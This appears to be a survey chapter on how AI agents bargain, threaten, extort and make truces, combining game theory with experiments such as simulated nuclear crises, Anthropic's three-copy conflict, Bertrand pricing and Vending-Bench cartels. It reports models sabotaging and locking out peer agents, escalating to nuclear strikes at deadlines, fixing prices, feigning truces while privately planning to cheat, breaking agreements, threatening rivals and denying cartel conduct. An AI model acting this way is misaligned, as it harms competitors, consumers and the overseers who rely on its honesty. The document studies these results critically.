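Agents that can't read each other's programs can still sign contracts that ordinary software enforces. *Get It Cooperating* (Yan, Jiang and colleagues, 2024) tested this early on by letting GPT-4 agents propose penalties for selfish behaviour, which the game's code then collected. Contracts raised the combined reward from 20 to 60 in a Prisoner's Dilemma, from 60 to 84 in a game about funding a public good, and from 10.3 to 13.7 in a game where agents could pick apples faster than they grew back. Each result comes from only 5 or 10 runs. When the agents could also choose whom to contract with and for how long, they did worse, apparently because they couldn't handle the extra options.

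In *Commitment To Cooperation With Self-Negotiated Contracts*, Wyse, Bustos and colleagues (2026) tested newer models in July 2026, including GPT-4.1, Claude Haiku 4.5 and models from the Llama and Qwen families. Two copies of the same model cross a board of red and blue squares. One starts with red chips and the other with blue, and each move uses up a chip of the square's colour. Reaching the goal earns 20 points, plus 5 for every chip left over. On some boards each player needs the other's chips, while on others only one player can finish alone.

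Without contracts, the players could promise to pay for each other's moves, but broke 32% of these promises on average. When they could negotiate a contract in advance over which squares each would pay for, and code enforced it, the share of games in which both reached the goal rose from 60% to 79%. On the unequal boards, the dependent player's average score rose by 68%, while the independent player's didn't change significantly.

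The scoring helps explain why the stronger side gained so little. A player that can finish alone gets 70 points without a deal, and it still gets 70 if it covers two of its partner's squares and the partner covers two of its own. Almost half of these contracts on unequal boards assigned each side the same number of squares, so the stronger player often didn't use its leverage.

Another type of contract let players promise to give each other points if they reached the goal, so the dependent player could offer points directly in exchange for help. On unequal boards, independent players that made take-it-or-leave-it offers were promised an average of 7.4 more points than they promised in return. These offers may not have caused the gain, because the models chose their own tactics. The dependent player also hands over its promised points only if it reaches the goal itself, so the independent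 player's actual gain can be lower.

A test that varied what GPT-4.1 could see provides better evidence on leverage. When both players could see each other's chips and best routes, the independent player negotiated a net 12.9 points, compared with 5.1 when neither could. It evidently bargained harder once it could see how much the other player needed it. Always speaking first may also have helped, since the first speaker got about 60% of the promised points even on boards where the players were equally placed.

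How the agents recorded a contract also mattered. In a third version, they kept the agreement in ordinary language, and another model decided whether each move fell under it. On boards where both players needed help, both finished only 46% of the time, compared with 61% without a contract and 79% with one in code. Both kinds of contract covered a similar number of squares, usually not quite enough to reach the goal. But agents with a contract in ordinary language made fewer additional trades, often explaining that they already had a deal. Poor enforcement wasn't the cause, since the judging model made only three errors in 1,155 approved moves.

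Each model played only a copy of itself, so these results don't show whether a more capable model would write contracts that favor itself over a weaker partner.

### When a binding contract still fails

A binding contract can still deliver less than it promises. *TradeWar* (Kong, Yang and Hou, October 2026) describes a simulation in which six countries negotiate over tariffs and shares of each other's trade. A deal takes effect only after both countries have signed it and software has checked that its terms are possible. Deliveries still depend on capacity, so if an exporter can produce 100 units and its customers are entitled to 150, some of them get less than they signed for. A deal can also hurt countries that didn't take part, because giving one supplier a 30% share of a market leaves the others to divide the remaining 70%.

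The researchers scored each country on growth, inflation, unemployment, trade balance and supplies. All the language-model agents used GPT-4o-mini, a small, old model, but differed in what they could remember and learn.

| Agent | Proposals accepted | Final score |
|---|---|---|
| Random choices | 15% | 38.4 |
| Fixed rules | 35% | 46.9 |
| Model with instructions only | 75% | 57.1 |
| Model with memory of the current game | 80% | 60.2 |
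| Model that also learns from results | 85% | 68.8 |

In Kong and colleagues' table, ranking the agents by agreement rate gives the same order as ranking them by score, but the size of the gaps differs. Going from fixed rules to a language model raised agreement by 40 percentage points and the score by about 10 points, while the adaptive agent scored almost 12 points higher than the basic model with only 10 percentage points more agreement. This supports a narrower claim than their conclusion that the agreement rate is a poor guide to what deals are worth.

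Some of that improvement came from remembering how earlier deals had turned out. In a further test, two versions of the adaptive agent played 20 games in a row, and only one could carry lessons from one game to the next. Both scored about 58 at first, but over the last three games the version with memory averaged 73.2, compared with 65.2 for the other. The version with memory had learned, for example, to change partners when a supplier signed deals it couldn't fulfil.

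## When do threats work between agents?

An agent that can't get the terms it wants by agreement may try a threat. In *Arms and Influence* (1966), Thomas Schelling distinguished two kinds. A deterrent threat is meant to keep the other side from doing something: "If you undercut me, I will start a price war." A compellent threat is meant to make the other side do something, or stop something it is already doing: "Take down your listing by noon, or I will knock your website offline."

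Compellence is usually harder than deterrence. A deterrent threat can stand for years, and the target complies by doing nothing, which outsiders may not notice. A compellent threat needs a deadline, because otherwise the target can keep promising to comply later. Complying with a compellent threat is also visible, so it may invite further demands.

### The target's test

Suppose A demands 20 units from B and threatens an attack that would cost B 50. If B cares only about its units, it should comply when

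chance of punishment × harm from punishment > cost of complying

Here B should pay if it thinks an attack is more than 40% likely. A threat fails this test if B thinks the attack is too unlikely or would do too little harm. Oesterheld and colleagues included both kinds of failing threat in their prompts when they tested surrogate goals, which redirect threats towards something the user doesn't care about. An immortal being has nothing to fear from a death threat, and a parent threatened with a month without television has no reason to expect that their child can enforce it.

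The test assumes that paying prevents the attack. If B thinks A is 30% likely to attack even after being paid, B should pay only if an attack is more than 70% likely without payment. An agent with a reputation for violence may find it hard to extract payment, because its targets doubt that paying will protect them. The cost of complying also includes later demands. If paying 20 now would lead to another 15 in demands, B should pay only if an attack is more than 70% likely without payment, even if paying is sure to prevent it.

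Some agents may not weigh threats this way. In *Inter-Agent Influence* (2026), agents that withheld approval after a threat said in 77% of cases that the threat did not affect their assessment.

### The threatener's problem

Carrying out a threat usually hurts the threatener too. Suppose attacking would leave A 10 units worse off. Once B has refused, A would take that loss without getting the 20 units it wanted. If the two will never meet again and B knows A's payoffs, B should expect A not to attack, and so should refuse.

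A can make its threat credible by committing to the attack in advance, or the threat may be credible because A has a reputation to protect. If A loses 10 units by attacking and expects to threaten ten more targets for 20 units each, attacking B is worthwhile if it raises each target's chance of paying by more than five percentage points. But if A commits to attacking after every refusal, it loses 10 units each time a threat fails, so it gains on average only if more than a third of its targets pay.

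A doesn't have to make punishment certain, since B will pay if the chance of punishment is above 40%. Schelling described threats that "leave something to chance", in which the threatener takes a step that might lead to disaster without deciding to bring it about. Such a threat can be easier to believe than a promise to do something ruinous on purpose, but it also puts the threatener at risk.

### Choosing a threat before the talks

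John Nash's original bargaining solution took the disagreement point as given. In *Two-Person Cooperative Games* (1953), he let the players choose it. Each side first declares what it will do if the talks fail, and is bound to do it. The two then bargain, and the result of carrying out both threats serves as the disagreement point. If they are dividing 100 units, and their disagreement points are d1 for A and d2 for B, A's share is

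(100 + d1 − d2) / 2

Suppose A would lose 5 units and B would lose 25 if bargaining broke down, so d1 is −5 and d2 is −25. A then gets 60 units and B gets 40. A threat therefore helps the side making it only if carrying it out would hurt the other side more. If both sides would lose 25, the split stays at 50 to 50.

B can also make threats. Suppose it can retaliate in a way that would make A lose 15 units and B lose 5, whether or not A attacks. The table shows how they would divide the 100 units, with A's share first.

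| If the talks fail | B walks away | B retaliates |
|---|---|---|
| A walks away | 50, 50 | 45, 55 |
| A attacks | 60, 40 | 55, 45 |

A does better by threatening to attack, and B does better by threatening to retaliate, regardless of what the other chooses. They agree to a 55 to 45 split. Carrying out both threats would destroy 50 units, but in Nash's model the two sides always reach an agreement, so the threats are never carried out.

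An agent that makes a large enough threat can get more than the whole surplus. If B would lose 125 units from A's attack instead of 25, and can't retaliate, A's share is 110: all 100 units of surplus plus 10 of B's own. An agent also gains by finding an attack that would harm itself less, even if it never uses it. When B would lose 25 units, reducing A's own loss from 5 units to 1 raises A's share from 60 to 62.

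Nash avoided the question of whether a threatener would follow through by assuming that threats are binding. He also assumed that both sides know all the payoffs. When they don't, some talks will fail and the threats will be carried out, so larger threats will do more damage.

### Extortion without a message

An agent can build a threat into the way it plays a repeated game. In 2012, the computational biologist William Press and the physicist Freeman Dyson showed how to do this in the Prisoner's Dilemma. In their version, both players get 3 for cooperating and 1 for defecting. If only one defects, the defector gets 5 and the other gets 0. They found strategies that force the following relationship between the long-run averages, whatever B does:

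A's average − 1 = χ × (B's average − 1)

The 1 is what each gets from mutual defection, and χ (the Greek letter chi) is the extortion factor. If χ is 3, A's gain over mutual defection is always three times B's. A needs to remember only the previous round. One strategy with χ = 3 uses these probabilities:

| Previous round | Chance that A cooperates |
|---|---|
| Both cooperated | 11/13 (85%) |
| Only A cooperated | 1/2 (50%) |
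| Only B cooperated | 7/26 (27%) |
| Both defected | 0 |

If B always cooperates, A cooperates in 7 of every 11 rounds on average. A then averages about 3.73 and B about 1.91, so their gains over mutual defection are about 2.73 and 0.91. If B always defects, both end up with 1.

Suppose B tries small changes and keeps those that raise its score. Cooperating more raises B's score, so B drifts towards full cooperation, but A gains three times as much at each step. A longer memory doesn't help B. Press and Dyson proved that, against a fixed strategy based only on the last round, any score a player can get by remembering more rounds can also be reached by remembering just one.

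A player that understands the strategy can treat it as an ultimatum. If B refuses by defecting, it loses 0.91 points per round and A loses 2.73. If A can change its strategy, this gives it a reason to switch to a fair one, which would give both players 3 points per round. B would lose about 9 points over ten rounds of refusal and recover them within nine rounds of fair play. But if A is a simple script that can't change, refusing only hurts both of them. B therefore has to work out both what A is doing and whether A can respond to refusal.

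Threats may not work on language models that always defect. *SODE* (2026) tested language-model agents against extortionate and generous strategies. Alibaba's Qwen3 frequently reasoned that if the opponent cooperates with probability p, cooperating earns 3p and defecting earns 4p + 1, so defecting is always better. This reasoning ignores how Qwen3's own choice affects what the opponent does in the next round. An agent that always reasons this way can't be extorted, but it gets only 1 per round from an extorter, or from a fair partner that stops cooperating with defectors.

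### Extorters in a population

Extortion works less well once it becomes common, because two extorters who meet each score 1. Suppose a population contains only extorters with χ = 3 and players that always cooperate. The extorters outscore the cooperators only when they make up less than 44% of the population. Extorters do even worse among players that copy their opponent's last move, because they score 1 against these players, who score 3 against each other.

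*Evolution of extortion in Iterated Prisoner's Dilemma games* (Christian Hilbe, Martin Nowak and Karl Sigmund, 2013) found that extortion can help cooperation get started in reasonably large populations but doesn't last there, while in very small populations it persists. Extortion also does well when two separate populations play against each other, and it benefits the one that adapts more slowly. *From extortion to generosity* (Alexander Stewart and Joshua Plotkin, 2013) reported that large populations tend to favour generous strategies, which bear more than their share of the loss when players don't fully cooperate.

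A developer that releases many copies of an extortionate agent could therefore hurt its own users whenever two copies meet. But the finding about slow adaptation suggests that an agent whose behaviour stays fixed for months might successfully extort opponents that adjust every day, for the same reason that a driver who can't swerve wins at Chicken.

### Simulated nuclear crises

Experiments are needed to show whether language models respond to threats as the theory predicts. In *AI Arms and Influence*, Payne (2026) had GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 3 Flash play the leaders of two fictional nuclear powers. Each pair of models played six games, and each model played one against itself, for 21 games and 329 turns in total. Newer models have since replaced all three.

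On every turn, each model assessed the situation, predicted the opponent's move, announced its intended action, and then chose an action, which could differ from the announcement. Both sides acted at the same time, choosing from 30 options that ranged from complete surrender through sanctions and conventional war to a nuclear attack on cities. The side that chose the more aggressive option gained territory, and a large enough lead won the game. Nuclear-level actions carried a 5% to 15% risk of an accident that made the action more extreme than the model had chosen.

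Payne measured how often the opponent stepped down on the following turn. The paper gives several figures, which cover different events.

| Event | Cases | Opponent de-escalated |
|---|---|---|
| Any nuclear-level action, including announcements | 268 | 25% |
| Actions at or above the level of tactical nuclear use, main text | Not stated | 18% |
| Actions at or above the same level, appendix | 28 | 14% |
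| Explicit threats of the form "if you do X, I will do Y" | 285 | 27% |

The two figures for tactical use, meaning strikes on military targets, don't match, but retreat was uncommon by every measure. Payne concludes that threats provoked counter-escalation more often than compliance. The figures for explicit threats don't quite establish this, because the other 73% include opponents that stayed at the same level as well as those that escalated. Payne's measure therefore suits compellence better than deterrence. In one game, GPT-5.2 threatened to respond if its opponent advanced further or used nuclear weapons. An opponent that stayed where it was would have complied, but the measure would count the threat as a failure.

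The 27% rate also doesn't show whether threats helped or made matters worse, because there is no comparison with how often opponents stepped down on turns without a threat. GPT-5.2 made 241 of the 285 explicit threats, so the overall rate mostly describes how others reacted to one model that often failed to follow through.

Press accounts add to the confusion. King's College London's announcement, *King's study finds AI chose nuclear signalling in 95% of simulated crises* (2026), uses 95% for nuclear signalling, threats of nuclear strikes and tactical nuclear use. In the paper, at least one side engaged in nuclear signalling in all 21 games, and both did in 95%. Tactical use occurred in 95% of games and threats of strategic attack in 76%. The figure for tactical use also counts all higher-level choices, including two described as a threat and a final warning, so actual strikes may have been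 less common. Payne's own summary, *Shall we play a game?* (2026), applies the 25% rate of de-escalation to tactical use, but in the paper the rate covers all nuclear-level actions.

### Signals, actions and accidents

GPT-5.2's actions matched its announcements 75% of the time, Claude's 72% and Gemini's 50%. Claude matched its announcements 84% of the time at low levels of conflict, but went further than it had announced in 70% of its actions at middle levels and 60% at high ones. Opponents kept misjudging Claude even though they could see its recent record.

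This may have helped Claude win territory, but it isn't a good way to make threats work. A target has little reason to comply if it will face more punishment than the threatener announced whatever it does. Believable threats didn't guarantee restraint either. When Claude played itself, each side rated the other as highly credible, yet the game reached nuclear use by turn 4 and ended on turn 7.

Accidents made reassurance even harder. They happened in 18 of the 21 games. Only the side responsible knew that the escalation was unintended, and no model ever told its opponent. In Payne's examples, the opponents took accidents as evidence of aggressive intent. One side's accident could therefore convince the other that it would be attacked whether or not it backed down.

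### The effect of deadlines

Nine games had no deadline except a limit of 40 turns. The other 12 had deadlines of 12 to 20 turns, after which the side holding more territory would win, but half of these games ended in an outright victory well before the deadline. The table leaves out the three games in which a model played itself.

| Model | Wins without a deadline | Wins with a deadline |
|---|---|---|
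| Claude Sonnet 4 | 6 of 6 | 2 of 6 |
| GPT-5.2 | 0 of 4 | 6 of 8 |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 1 of 4 | 3 of 8 |

GPT-5.2 reached the level of tactical nuclear use in 17% of its games without a deadline and in all of its games with a deadline. In a contest over mineral rights, it was behind on the final turn. It reasoned that there was "no future turn to recover", chose a limited nuclear strike and won.

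The target's test helps explain this. Nobody can retaliate after the last turn, so a threat to do so loses its force. A player about to lose also gives up more by holding back. GPT-5.2 gained from surprise as well, because its opponents had learned to expect restraint. But surprise doesn't help a threat, which works only if the target believes it before any attack.

The two groups of games differed in their stories and stakes as well as their deadlines. In one scenario with a deadline, the side that hesitated faced annihilation, and in another, defeat could mean the execution of the losing side's leaders. Payne acknowledges that the design can't fully separate the effect of the deadline from that of the story. A cleaner test would run the same story with and without a deadline.

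### Coercion in the Arctic

How a crisis is framed can also change how models behave. *Strategic Coercion Within Alliances* (Adl and Williams, May 2026) reported 3,604 simulated games based on the American push to acquire Greenland. Eight models, including GPT-5.4, Claude Opus 4.7 and DeepSeek V3.2, played the United States, Denmark, Greenland, NATO, Russia and Canada. In each of five rounds, every player chose one of eight actions, four of which counted as escalation: military posturing, economic pressure, aggressive rhetoric and threats to leave an alliance.

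In the English-language games, escalation made up 10.7% of actions under a neutral description, 10.9% when the prompt emphasised international law and Greenland's right to decide its own future, and 28.6% when the prompt presented American coercion as a real possibility. All eight models scored higher under the coercion framing on the study's combined index of escalation, dishonesty and norm violations. Claude Opus 4.7 changed least and Kimi K2.6 most.

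These rates combine all six roles, so they don't show how much of the rise came from the United States applying pressure and how much from others resisting it. They also don't show whether the pressure worked. In the researchers' simplest model, the United States gains from applying pressure, and Denmark gives in because it gets 1 point for doing so and 0 for resisting. The prediction changes if Denmark values resistance for its own sake, or if enough allies share the burden of opposing the United States.

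A more basic problem is that some of the data didn't come from language models. Of the 3,615 stored files, which include 11 reruns, Adl and Williams classified 2,185 as real model calls, 1,160 as output from a stand-in program and 270 as uncertain. They based their main conclusions on the English games, but 15% of those files were also stand-ins or uncertain. If these files are spread evenly across the framings, they can't account for the whole rise of 18 percentage points, though they could have changed its size.

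The problem is worse for the finding that the United States won concessions without coercion in 58 games. Of these, 49 were in Danish or Chinese, and no game in either language was a confirmed model call. In 32 of the 58, the United States made the same five moves in the same order, a pattern that may reflect the stand-in program more than diplomacy.

### What a scripted crisis can show

A simulation's rules affect whether a target does better by complying with a threat or refusing it. In Payne's games, backing down usually meant losing territory, and some prompts warned that the player would also lose its allies. Nuclear strikes weakened both sides' forces, but the scoring didn't count deaths. Threats to destroy cities also counted for much less in the territorial scoring until someone had used tactical nuclear weapons. Since complying could do a player great harm and punishment only limited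 harm, refusing a threat could be a sensible way to play. None of the models chose any of the eight options for making concessions, but this doesn't show that they would refuse to concede under other rules.

Presenting a decision as a game can also change whether a model takes part. According to *Don't Want Your LLM to Recommend Nuclear Strike?* (2026), several models refused to answer direct questions about using nuclear weapons, but all nine models tested took part when the same decision was a move in an academic game.

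In *I'm Sorry, Dave. I'm Afraid I Can't De-escalate*, Panda and Reddie (2026) argue that games between models provide evidence about models, not about how human leaders would behave. They suspect that models escalate partly because of the text they were trained on. Classic works on nuclear strategy focus on threats and resolve, and governments publicly overstate their willingness to use nuclear weapons because deterrence depends on it. Much less has been written about how to accept defeat or end a limited nuclear war. This explanation is plausible, but neither they nor Payne tested it by changing a model's training.

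Payne suggests that training on human ratings made GPT-5.2 restrained, and that deadline pressure overcame this restraint. Panda and Reddie also credit him with nearly the opposite idea, that such training makes models more prone to escalate.

Evidence about the models themselves is still useful to anyone deploying agents. Payne told Axios, in *AI really likes using nuclear weapons in simulated war scenarios* (2026), that nobody is giving a chatbot control of missiles, but that models already advise human strategists. His games and the Arctic study both suggest that a model's advice could depend heavily on how someone describes the crisis, so a test under one description is a poor guide to the model's behaviour under another.

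Finding out whether threats work would require a different experiment. Researchers could run pairs of games that are identical except that only one includes a threat. When the threat is meant to deter an action, they could count not taking that action as compliance. They could then vary the chance of punishment, the harm it does and how much the threatened agent loses by complying, and see whether agents start to comply where the test predicts.

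## How do agents reach truces, and do they keep them?

Two agents that keep attacking each other can usually both gain by stopping. A truce is an agreement to stop, with or without anyone to enforce it. When Wyse and colleagues' agents signed contracts, software carried out the terms. Agents that meet in a market or on a shared computer often have no such software, so each needs its own reason to keep the truce.

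### What holds a truce together

An agent's reason to keep a truce usually comes from the later consequences of breaking it. A truce can last without outside enforcement if the agents expect to meet again, can detect cheating, and can punish it.

Suppose three agents sell the same drink from neighbouring vending machines. Each pays $1.50 a bottle, and they agree to charge $2.15. Customers buy 300 bottles a day, all from the cheapest machine, or equally from each if the prices match. If every agent keeps the deal, each sells 100 bottles at a profit of 65 cents, which makes $65 a day. An agent that charges $2.14 while the others charge $2.15 sells all 300 and makes $192 that day. The next day the other two cut their prices to $1.50 permanently, so no agent makes a profit after that.

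Let δ be an agent's discount factor for a wait of one day. Honouring the deal for ever is worth 65 + 65δ + 65δ² and so on, which adds up to 65 / (1 − δ). The deal holds if this is at least as much as one day of cheating:

65 / (1 − δ) ≥ 192

This is true when δ is at least about 0.66. Hardly any business would give up a third of its money to get paid a day earlier, so impatience alone would rarely break the deal. But δ also includes the chance that the deal will collapse overnight for some other reason, and an agent that puts this chance at 40% would do better to cheat today.

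Whether the deal holds also depends on the number of sellers and how long the others take to notice a breach. The table gives the smallest δ at which it holds.

| Sellers | Others react after one day | Others react after a week |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.49 | 0.90 |
| 3 | 0.66 | 0.94 |
| 8 | 0.87 | 0.98 |

With eight sellers, each earns only about $24 a day from the deal but could still make $192 by breaking it. If the others react slowly, the cheat gets several days of full sales instead of one.

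The punishment also has to take away more than the cheat gained. If the other two sellers only match the new price of $2.14, all three then earn $64 a day. The cheat gained $127 on the first day and loses $1 on each later day, so it comes out ahead unless the market lasts another 127 days. If the other two instead cut their price to cost, the cheat's gain would be gone in two days, and all three could then go back to $2.15. But those two days would also cost each honest seller $130, which is the usual problem with threats: carrying them out hurts whoever made them.

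### A known last day and a shift in power

If everyone knows that the market closes on day 365, nobody can later punish a seller for cheating that day, so all three sellers should undercut. Since they will undercut on day 365 regardless of what happens on day 364, they have no reason to keep the deal on day 364 either, and the same reasoning applies to every earlier day, back to the first.

Real bargainers needn't follow this reasoning all the way, because each may doubt that the others will. David Kreps and three other economists showed in 1982 that a small chance of facing a partner who cooperates until cheated can keep cooperation going for most of a long game. Suppose two days are left in the drinks market. A seller that waits until the last day to cheat makes an extra $65 if its rivals hold to the deal. If a rival undercuts today, the seller that waited makes nothing, but it could have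 made $96 by cheating today too. Waiting is better if the seller thinks its rivals are more than about 60% likely to hold.

The political scientist James Fearon described a different weakness in *Rationalist Explanations for War* (1995). Two sides may fight even when both would prefer a particular deal, because one of them is about to grow stronger and can't commit to not using that strength later.

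Suppose A and B share a resource that yields 100 units a day for ten days. Each side would lose 100 units by fighting, and the winner would get all of the resource's remaining yield. A has a 70% chance of winning a fight today, but B gets an upgrade tonight that will cut A's chance to 30%. If they fight today, A can expect 600 units and B 200, so both would do better with a peaceful split of 700 to 300. But from tomorrow, B could expect 530 units from fighting over the remaining 900, so it will insist on at least that much. Even if B hands over all of today's 100 units, A gets no more than 470. A therefore attacks today, even though neither side has misjudged the other.

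The problem gets worse when the thing in dispute would make whoever holds it stronger, as a hill overlooking the border would for either of two armies. Control of a shared computer is like this, because an agent needs it to do its work and can also use it to shut the others out.

### Three copies with conflicting orders

Anthropic put its models in this position in an experiment inspired by behaviour it had seen in real use, according to its *Patterns and problems in emerging multiagent systems* (August 2026). Three copies of the same Claude model each had their own virtual machine (a computer simulated in software) and orders to rewrite a program on a fourth machine in a new programming language. Each copy's orders named a different language, so at most one could fully succeed, and none knew at the start that the others existed. Each run lasted four hours, and Anthropic ran about 120 for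 each model.

Every model soon assumed that the others were obstructing its work on purpose, and began to sabotage them while protecting its own changes. Copies stopped each other's programs, took away each other's access, and disguised their own software as something harmless or as another copy's. Some of the sabotage ran and restarted automatically, so it kept doing damage without further decisions by the copy that started it.

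Anthropic sorted the runs by how they ended. In a resolution by force, one copy locked the others out. In a resolution by passivity, which amounts to surrender, all but one copy refused to go on. In a truce, every copy agreed to a settlement, such as by standing down. The other runs reached no resolution.

Claude Mythos 5 reached a truce in 98% of its 120 runs, and Sonnet 5 came second. Most runs with the older Sonnet 4.6 and Opus 4.6 ended by force or not at all, with dozens of conflicts still unresolved after four hours. Most runs with Opus 4.8 and the two Mythos models settled within two hours.

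Truces tended to begin when a copy worked out that the others had conflicting orders and were not hostile. It then wrote to them in a shared file or in the notes attached to a code change. In many of these runs, the copies apologised, removed their sabotage, explained the conflict and asked a human to decide. One Opus 4.8 copy wrote that its peers "have behaved with integrity" and that it had not.

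A copy can send this kind of message whether or not it is true, but the other copies may still believe it here, because it explains everything they have seen, including why their own orders keep failing. A copy has much less reason to lock another out first if it thinks the other is a colleague with a different assignment rather than a saboteur.

Asking a human for a decision also makes a truce easier to keep, because the copies only have to trust each other until someone answers. The experiment stopped after four hours, so it can't show how long a truce would last if nobody answered.

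### More peace, or faster force?

The 98% figure describes how the runs ended, but some were far from peaceful earlier. In some runs with Mythos Preview and Mythos 5, one copy won by force, locking the others out, then undid the lockout and made a truce. Anthropic reports that Mythos-class models often locked the others out before they settled matters productively. It concludes that a model better at carrying out tasks isn't necessarily better at coordinating, and may resort to force sooner.

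So greater capability seems to have raised both. Stronger models could end the conflict more quickly by either route, while Sonnet 4.6 and Opus 4.6 often couldn't end it at all. But capability doesn't seem to decide which route a model takes, since Sonnet 5 made more truces than Mythos Preview, which belongs to Anthropic's more capable class.

The reversals are hard to explain by self-interest. A copy that has locked out both rivals has nothing more to fear from them and can finish its task, so by Fearon's reasoning it should never hand back the access that lets them fight again. A model that does so must care about something besides finishing, such as not harming the people whose work it has blocked, or letting its users decide the question instead of settling it by force. Mythos Preview expressed this kind of worry in its written reasoning in one run, where it had the power to cut off the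 others and weighed the harm to "real colleagues" against the prospect of an endless struggle.

Anthropic suspects that a good outcome depends partly on whether a model consistently considers how the others see the situation and will react. It attributes the worst behaviour of Sonnet 4.6 and Opus 4.6 to failing to do this. That explanation fits the runs, but newer models differ from older ones in training as well as ability, and the experiment doesn't separate the effects of the two.

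Each copy also faced only copies of itself. When one Mythos 5 copy thinks of a truce, the other two are probably close to thinking of it too, and they are likely to interpret any agreement the same way. A mixed group would be a harder test. If Mythos 5 gave access back to an Opus 4.6 agent that then resumed its sabotage, the habit that produced a 98% truce rate among copies would leave Mythos 5's user worse off.

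### Agreeing on prices without talking

Copies can also reach agreements that nobody outside the group would want. In the same report, Anthropic had three to eight agents sell the same product in a Bertrand game, where customers buy from the cheapest seller. Each agent paid a wholesale price of 10 and tried to maximise its own profit. In a single round, undercutting should drive prices close to 10.

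When the agents had a private channel, they began to collude almost immediately. In the first round, one agent pointed out that they all had the same costs, so a price war "just burns everyone's margin". By the third round, they had explicitly agreed on minimum prices. Without the channel, they still colluded by watching a public board of listings and matching each other's prices to the penny.

Identical prices don't prove collusion, because fierce competition would also produce them, at a level near 10. Collusion would keep prices higher, but Anthropic doesn't report the price level for these runs. If prices did stay well above cost, the board may well be the reason. It let each agent see a price cut at once, and quick detection makes a deal easier to maintain, even among eight sellers.

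In a different experiment in the report, agents had no way to agree to limit their requests. They had to get jobs through a system with limited capacity, and each kept sending requests as often as 30 times a second. In one run they sent 2.4 million requests and the system accepted 117. They would all have done better if they had all sent fewer, but an agent that held back alone would only have left more room for the others.

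Similarity can also break a truce. Anthropic had agents play a repeated Prisoner's Dilemma in which they could talk to each other. They all settled on the same strategy and then defected at the same moment, which badly reduced their total reward. Copies that reason alike tend to spot the same opportunity to cheat at the same time. In the drinks market, three sellers that all cut to $2.14 on the same day make $64 each, instead of the $192 that one would make by cutting alone.

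### The vending machine cartels

The longest public record of deals between different models comes from Andon Labs, a San Francisco company that tests AI agents. In its *Vending-Bench 2*, a model starts with $500 and has one simulated year to run a vending machine. It finds suppliers, negotiates by email, sets prices and pays a daily fee of $2. Its score is the money in its account at the end. In the competitive version, Vending-Bench Arena, several models run machines at the same location. They can email, trade with and pay each other, but each has its own score.

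The Arena has most of what a self-enforcing price agreement needs. The sellers meet every day for a year, and customers almost always choose the cheapest option. The sellers also know which day is the last. For Mythos Preview, the instructions threatened to shut down the less profitable agents, according to *Andon Labs*, a page of notes on Anthropic's system card for that model.

In February 2026, Claude Opus 4.6 organised a cartel and recruited all three of its rivals, according to Claude World. The price of bottled water rose to $3, and the model congratulated itself on its price coordination. Futurism's *AIs Controlling Vending Machines Start Cartel After Being Told to Maximize Profits* adds that it steered competitors to expensive suppliers and denied it months later. It also sold chocolate bars at a large markup to rivals that had run short.

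Andon Labs' *Opus 4.8 on Vending-Bench* (May 2026) found that Opus 4.8 fixed prices less often than its predecessors and showed none of their other deceptive or power-seeking behaviour. It still joined some deals, and after one it raised the prices of its main drinks by about 34%. It tried to hold other agents to these deals, often by threatening a price war against those that dropped below the agreed price. In one message, it told a rival that the rival would "bleed out first" because Opus 4.8 and a third seller had much deeper reserves.

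This threat is well constructed because the sender says what the rival must do to end it, promises to keep prices steady if the rival complies, and explains why the punishment would hurt the rival more. In the drinks market, a price war costs every seller $65 a day in lost income. If a seller has to pay $65 a day in other costs, it can survive only three days with $200 left, but a month with $2,000.

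Andon Labs' June post *Fable 5 on Vending-Bench* (2026) covers five games between Claude Fable 5, Opus 4.8 and OpenAI's GPT-5.5. Only Fable 5 proposed price collusion. Opus 4.8 accepted its invitations, but GPT-5.5 never did. In one run, Fable 5 called price-fixing "unethical and illegal, even in a simulation" and later fixed prices anyway. In other business simulations, Fable 5 formed cartels in 9 of 12 runs and Opus 4.8 in 4 of 12. If the two models were equally inclined to collude, a difference this large would still occur about one time in ten.

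Fable 5 also sent around six times as many emails to other agents as Opus 4.8 did, which gave it more chances to make deals. That explains only part of the difference, because Fable 5's rate of emails about coordination was still more than twice Opus 4.8's after Andon Labs adjusted for the total number of emails.

### A price floor that lasted one move

In July 2026, Andon Labs put Claude Opus 5 against GPT-5.6 Sol and Kimi K3, a model from the Chinese company Moonshot AI. Each agent knew the others were AIs, but they used human names, so none could tell which model it was dealing with. They could complain to management, but management never stepped in.

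The prices in the drinks example come from this game, although the 300 daily sales don't. The Japanese site TechFeed recounts that GPT-5.6 Sol proposed a minimum price of $2.15 for drinks that cost $1.50. It then cut its own price to $2.14. Opus 5's water sales fell to zero overnight, according to Inc. Russia, and Opus 5 matched the lower price the next day. GPT-5.6 Sol responded by asking the management to fine or disqualify Opus 5.

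Opus 5 replied with the mild punishment from the worked example. Under that example's assumptions, GPT-5.6 Sol's move was profitable unless the sellers kept their price at $2.14 for more than four months.

The agents kept making deals after this. Opus 5 proposed dividing the market by having each agent sell different products. It turned down another price floor because it thought this might violate the Sherman Act, the main American law against cartels, although dividing a market can violate the same law. It also offered to end the price-cutting while planning, in its private reasoning, to look cooperative and keep cutting prices on the highest-margin goods. It dropped an agreement with Kimi K3 and said nothing about this for a week.

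A feigned truce like this makes sense only if the other side is slow to notice. The cheat then gets several days like the $192 day, and the rival may meanwhile keep its own prices high because it thinks the deal still holds.

Opus 5 also went into wholesale without being told to. It offered its competitors bulk discounts if they followed its retail prices and threatened a price war if they refused. Punishing a rival for breaking a price agreement is expensive, and controlling the rival's supplies could solve that problem. Cutting off a discount costs the supplier only its wholesale profit from that customer, whereas a price war costs it the profit on everything it sells. Fable 5 had a similar plan in June, to make a competitor dependent on it for stock.

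Andon Labs counted 11 agreements that Opus 5 broke, two that GPT-5.6 Sol broke and one that Kimi K3 broke. These are totals rather than rates, and Opus 5 had many chances to break agreements because it proposed or joined cartels in all six of its Arena games. Still, the count shows that its promises were unreliable. An opponent who knew its record would have had good reason to ignore its next offer, but the agents' human names hid which model was which, so players couldn't use what they had learned about Opus 5 in earlier games.

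### Did the deal-breakers make more money?

News reports have mixed up two results. TechRepublic's *Claude Opus 5 Vending Test Shows Profit-Driven AI Risks* attributes Opus 5's record balance of $11,182 to a competitive run and connects it with the broken agreements. That figure is the model's average over five solo runs, in which it had no rival agents to deceive. TechFeed gives final balances for the July Arena round of about $7,400 for GPT-5.6 Sol, $7,000 for Opus 5 and $3,200 for Kimi K3. Opus 5 broke the most agreements and finished second, but the gap of about $400 between it and GPT-5.6 Sol is too small to mean much.

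The newest results are in Andon Labs' *Opus 5.5, GPT-6 Sol and Grok 4.7 on Vending-Bench* (September 2026). The table compares each model's average balance when it ran alone with its balance in the Arena.

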